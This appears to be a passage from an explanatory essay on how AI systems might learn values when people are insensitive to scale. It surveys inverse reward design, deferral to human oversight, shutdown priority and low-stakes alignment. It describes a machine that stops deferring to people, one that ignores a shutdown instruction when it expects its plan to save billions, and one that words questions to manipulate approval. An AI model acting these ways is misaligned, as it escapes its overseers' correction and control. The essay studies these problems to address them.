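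This seems a more honest description of what the designers know than a single averaged curve. But the machine still has to choose what to do when its options are unranked. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and concedes that none is ideal. In the eight-billion example, a million people die if the machine does nothing.

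### Treating the learned reward as local evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a machine should trust a reward function only in situations like those its designer had in mind. Their example is Alice, who wants a robot to fetch a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers that it might come across lava. The method has four steps:

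1. Alice writes a reward function that works well in the surroundings she is picturing, which contain no lava.
2. The robot treats what she wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good results, by their own true standards, in the surroundings they have in mind.
3. It works backwards to a probability for each possible true reward function. A function that penalises lava and one that ignores lava would have led to the same behaviour in Alice's surroundings, so what she wrote doesn't favour either.
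4. In a new place, it checks the options against many of the likely reward functions. They agree about dirt and disagree about lava, so it stays off the lava.

The assumption in the second step is

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the original surroundings),

where β is larger for better designers.

The same reasoning applies to a reward function that a machine learned from choices. Choices about small numbers of lives fit both a straight line and a curve that flattens later, so the machine should keep both as possibilities and become cautious when a decision involves billions of lives.

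Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps by measuring how often the robot ran into lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and in the test maps 5 percent of the squares were lava. When the robot could identify each type of terrain, the method reliably avoided lava that a robot following Alice's reward function literally would cross. It also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings, without a label for lava. It did worse when the robot first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to work backwards from routes planned on the sorted squares, which made it harder to infer what Alice wanted and how uncertain to be about it.

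In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the new maps, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

These are small artificial worlds, and the researchers considered only reward functions that are weighted sums of features. That restriction matters a great deal for scope. If the number of deaths were a single feature, every candidate function would be a straight line, and the learner could not represent uncertainty about the shape of the curve. The designers could split the number into separate features, such as the first 1,000 deaths and all deaths beyond that, and the weight on the second feature would then be as unknown as the weight on lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the restriction by allowing any set of reward functions for which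 the learner can approximately calculate probabilities, but someone still has to include the right curve in the set.

### What counts as caution

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* picks the plan that does best under whichever possible reward function is worst for that plan. An appendix explains that averaging over the reward functions would give the same plan as following a single average reward function, which ignores where they disagree. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little between the likely reward functions.

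There is also a statistical reason for caution. Suppose a machine compares a million equally good plans, and its estimate of each contains an independent random error. The plan with the highest estimate will typically look better than it is by nearly five standard deviations of that error. The more plans a machine compares, the more it is likely to overestimate the one it chooses, and its errors are probably largest for outcomes unlike any in its records.

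But planning for the worst case needs a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. The appendix shows that if the reward for one of two actions is set to zero, the machine will choose that action unless the other is better under every candidate. In the eight-billion example, with inaction set to zero, the machine acts only if both curves favour acting, so it accepts a risk of up to 1 in 8,000. With action set to zero instead, it acts unless both curves oppose acting, so it accepts a risk of up to 61 percent.

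Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. The robot's typical behaviour in training worked best in their tests, probably because the new maps still offered routes much like the old ones. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For decisions about billions of lives, there may be no typical behaviour to use as a reference point.

They also admit that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". Caution does more harm when inaction is dangerous too. Suppose a pandemic will kill two billion people unless the machine releases a treatment that has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If only deaths count, releasing it is better on both the linear and the logarithmic curve. On the linear curve, releasing it becomes worse if humanity's end would bring an additional loss E worth more than 12 billion deaths. A machine that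 plans for the worst case with inaction as its reference point would let two billion people die if even one of its candidates had an E that large. Armstrong's proposal to treat ambiguous extreme situations as slightly bad has the same difficulty when every available option leads to such a situation.

### Letting people decide

A machine that is unsure what people want can leave the decision to them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study when a machine whose only goal is to serve a person would leave the decision to that person. The machine can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either approves the plan or switches the machine off.

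Suppose the machine thinks a plan has a 60 percent chance of saving 100 lives and a 40 percent chance of costing 100. Carrying it out saves 20 lives on average. If the person can tell a good plan from a bad one, deferring saves 60, because the person blocks the bad plans. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, deferring saves

60 × (1 − e) − 40 × e = 60 − 100e

lives on average. This is better than acting alone only if e is below 0.4. A machine that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing from asking, and would lose something whenever the person made a mistake.

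Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the person is perfectly rational, the machine never does better by avoiding supervision. When the person makes mistakes, the machine will defer only if it is uncertain what the person wants, and even then not always. In 1,000 simulations, a machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, while machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

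This result is a problem for correcting scope insensitivity. A learner that has settled on pair A, in which the woman values every bird equally but compresses the numbers, expects her to misjudge decisions about very large numbers. Its estimate of e therefore rises, and it stops asking her just when its own mistakes would do the most harm. To keep deferring, it has to allow some chance that her flat answers reflect her values.

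Benavoli and colleagues also object to making people choose between options they can't compare. A man might care about both the number of people alive now and whether humanity continues, with no fixed exchange rate between them. If he must always pick one option, he may favour present lives one day and the future the next. The learner will then treat his inconsistency as random error, and a machine with no uncertainty will stop deferring to him, although his values haven't changed. The remedy is to let him answer that neither option is better, and to learn two separate scores. The machine then prefers a plan only when it is better on both. This prevents the learner from inventing an exchange rate, but as with Eckersley's partial ordering, the machine has no basis for a decision when the scores conflict.

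Finally, they propose that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the machine's task. If disobedience carried only a finite penalty, even one equivalent to a billion deaths, a machine that expected its plan to save two billion people would ignore the instruction. Absolute priority is hard to apply to a rule such as "do not kill", since driving to fetch coffee always carries some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think it works better for shutdown because the instruction is clear. But they assume that the machine can be stopped safely, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. If a machine is halfway through containing a pandemic, there may be nobody able to take over.

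### When human judgment is out of its depth

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, questions whether an AI can safely defer to people's judgment. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from, and he suspects that human values also fail in unfamiliar situations. People may judge sensibly only within a small and poorly defined range of situations. An AI that gave them great power very quickly could take them outside that range, where their values might produce essentially random judgments.

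Even an AI that isn't hostile and sincerely searches for whatever people would most approve of may find descriptions or arguments that win their approval for bad reasons. For a decision about billions of lives, it might discover that people approve a plan when told what percentage would die but reject the same plan when told the number. If the machine chooses its wording to get a particular answer, asking people offers little protection.

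Other researchers replied that people can also reason explicitly, and can notice when a situation is beyond their understanding. They expected quick intuitions to fail in strange situations, but were less sure that careful reasoning would, since it has already worked in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and it isn't clear what people should do while they are confused.

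The evidence on scope supports both sides. People who answer quickly often barely respond to numbers, and people who compare several sizes do better. But the philosophers who reasoned carefully about torture and dust specks still disagreed, so careful reasoning may prevent simple mistakes without leading people to one answer.

### Postponing what can't be undone

If people need time, a machine could keep their options open while they think. It would prevent disasters and put off any decision that couldn't be reversed, perhaps for generations. Some philosophers call such a period a *long reflection*. The idea is appealing when the stakes are large because people with very different value curves can agree that humanity should survive long enough to find out which curve is right.

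Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose people who decide now have a 30 percent chance of making a terrible permanent choice, and a century of reflection would reduce this to 10 percent. Suppose also that waiting brings some risk of extinction every year:

| Choice | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 100% | 70% |
| Wait, at 0.1% risk a year | 90% | 81% |
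| Wait, at 0.5% risk a year | 61% | 55% |

Waiting is better only if the yearly risk is below about 0.25 percent. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The calculation also leaves out the people a faster decision might have saved from dying during the century.

Some choices can't be put off, such as whether to release the treatment in the pandemic example. Putting off others works only if everyone waits. If one country or company can settle distant planets or create billions of digital minds on its own, someone would need the power to stop it, and giving anyone that much power could also be hard to undo.

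Dai's worry also applies to the reflection itself. He thinks people may eventually reach correct judgments given enough time and discussion with others who mean well, but perhaps only a small share would. While people reflect, other people's machines could be trying to change their minds. It is much easier to test whether an argument persuaded someone than to tell whether it informed or manipulated them, so machines may learn to persuade people faster than they learn to protect them from persuasion. People shielded from outside influence would also miss much of what they need to learn.

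### Keeping each decision small

Designers might avoid the problem by never letting the machine make a large decision. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of the machine's decisions, and only its average behaviour over a long time matters. If the machine starts to behave badly in new circumstances, people collect more data and retrain it before it does much harm.

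He makes this precise with three quantities: ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, k is the delay before the machine learns from its decisions, and T is the number of decisions. The aim is to keep the machine's total shortfall, compared with a machine that always served people's interests, to at most

a constant × ρ × k × √T.

If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Christiano's argument that training can achieve this relies partly on a mathematical condition that neural networks don't meet, although he expects something similar to hold for them. The limit is useful only while ρ is small. If one decision can kill everyone, ρ is at least eight billion lives, and the limit guarantees almost nothing.

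Christiano uses the low-stakes case to isolate one part of the problem, finding a good objective, and doesn't claim that it covers catastrophes. Applied to scope insensitivity, a restriction to low stakes would limit the machine to decisions about numbers of lives that people have some experience with. The machine could manage a clinic's budget or a town's flood defences without knowing how much worse a billion deaths would be than a million.

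The best objection is that many small decisions can add up to a large one. Christiano himself warns that a situation could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", each of which people fail to understand. Retraining corrects the machine only if someone recognises that its decisions are bad. Eckersley similarly argues that people asked for feedback can easily approve a chain of decisions whose combined result they would reject.

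A set of personal notes titled *Low vs high stakes alignment* describes a catastrophe that requires 100 conditions, none of them harmful alone. Christiano's definition covers this case. It measures the harm of a decision by assuming that the machine behaves well afterward, so it attributes almost no harm to the first 99 steps and the whole catastrophe to the hundredth. The situation was therefore never low-stakes, but people who looked only at the first 99 steps would have thought it was. The notes suggest counting each condition as harmful in itself. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, dividing the blame equally would assign 80 million deaths to each condition, so no step would count as small.

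Tiny risks add up in the same way. Suppose the designers forbid any decision that would kill more than 1,000 people on average. With eight billion people alive, this rule allows each decision a 1 in 8 million risk of extinction. After a million decisions at that limit, the chance of extinction is about 12 percent. The designers could limit the total risk instead, but how much total risk is acceptable again depends on the value curve. If they chose 1 in 8,000, each of the million decisions could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 8 billion, and nobody knows how to measure a risk that small.
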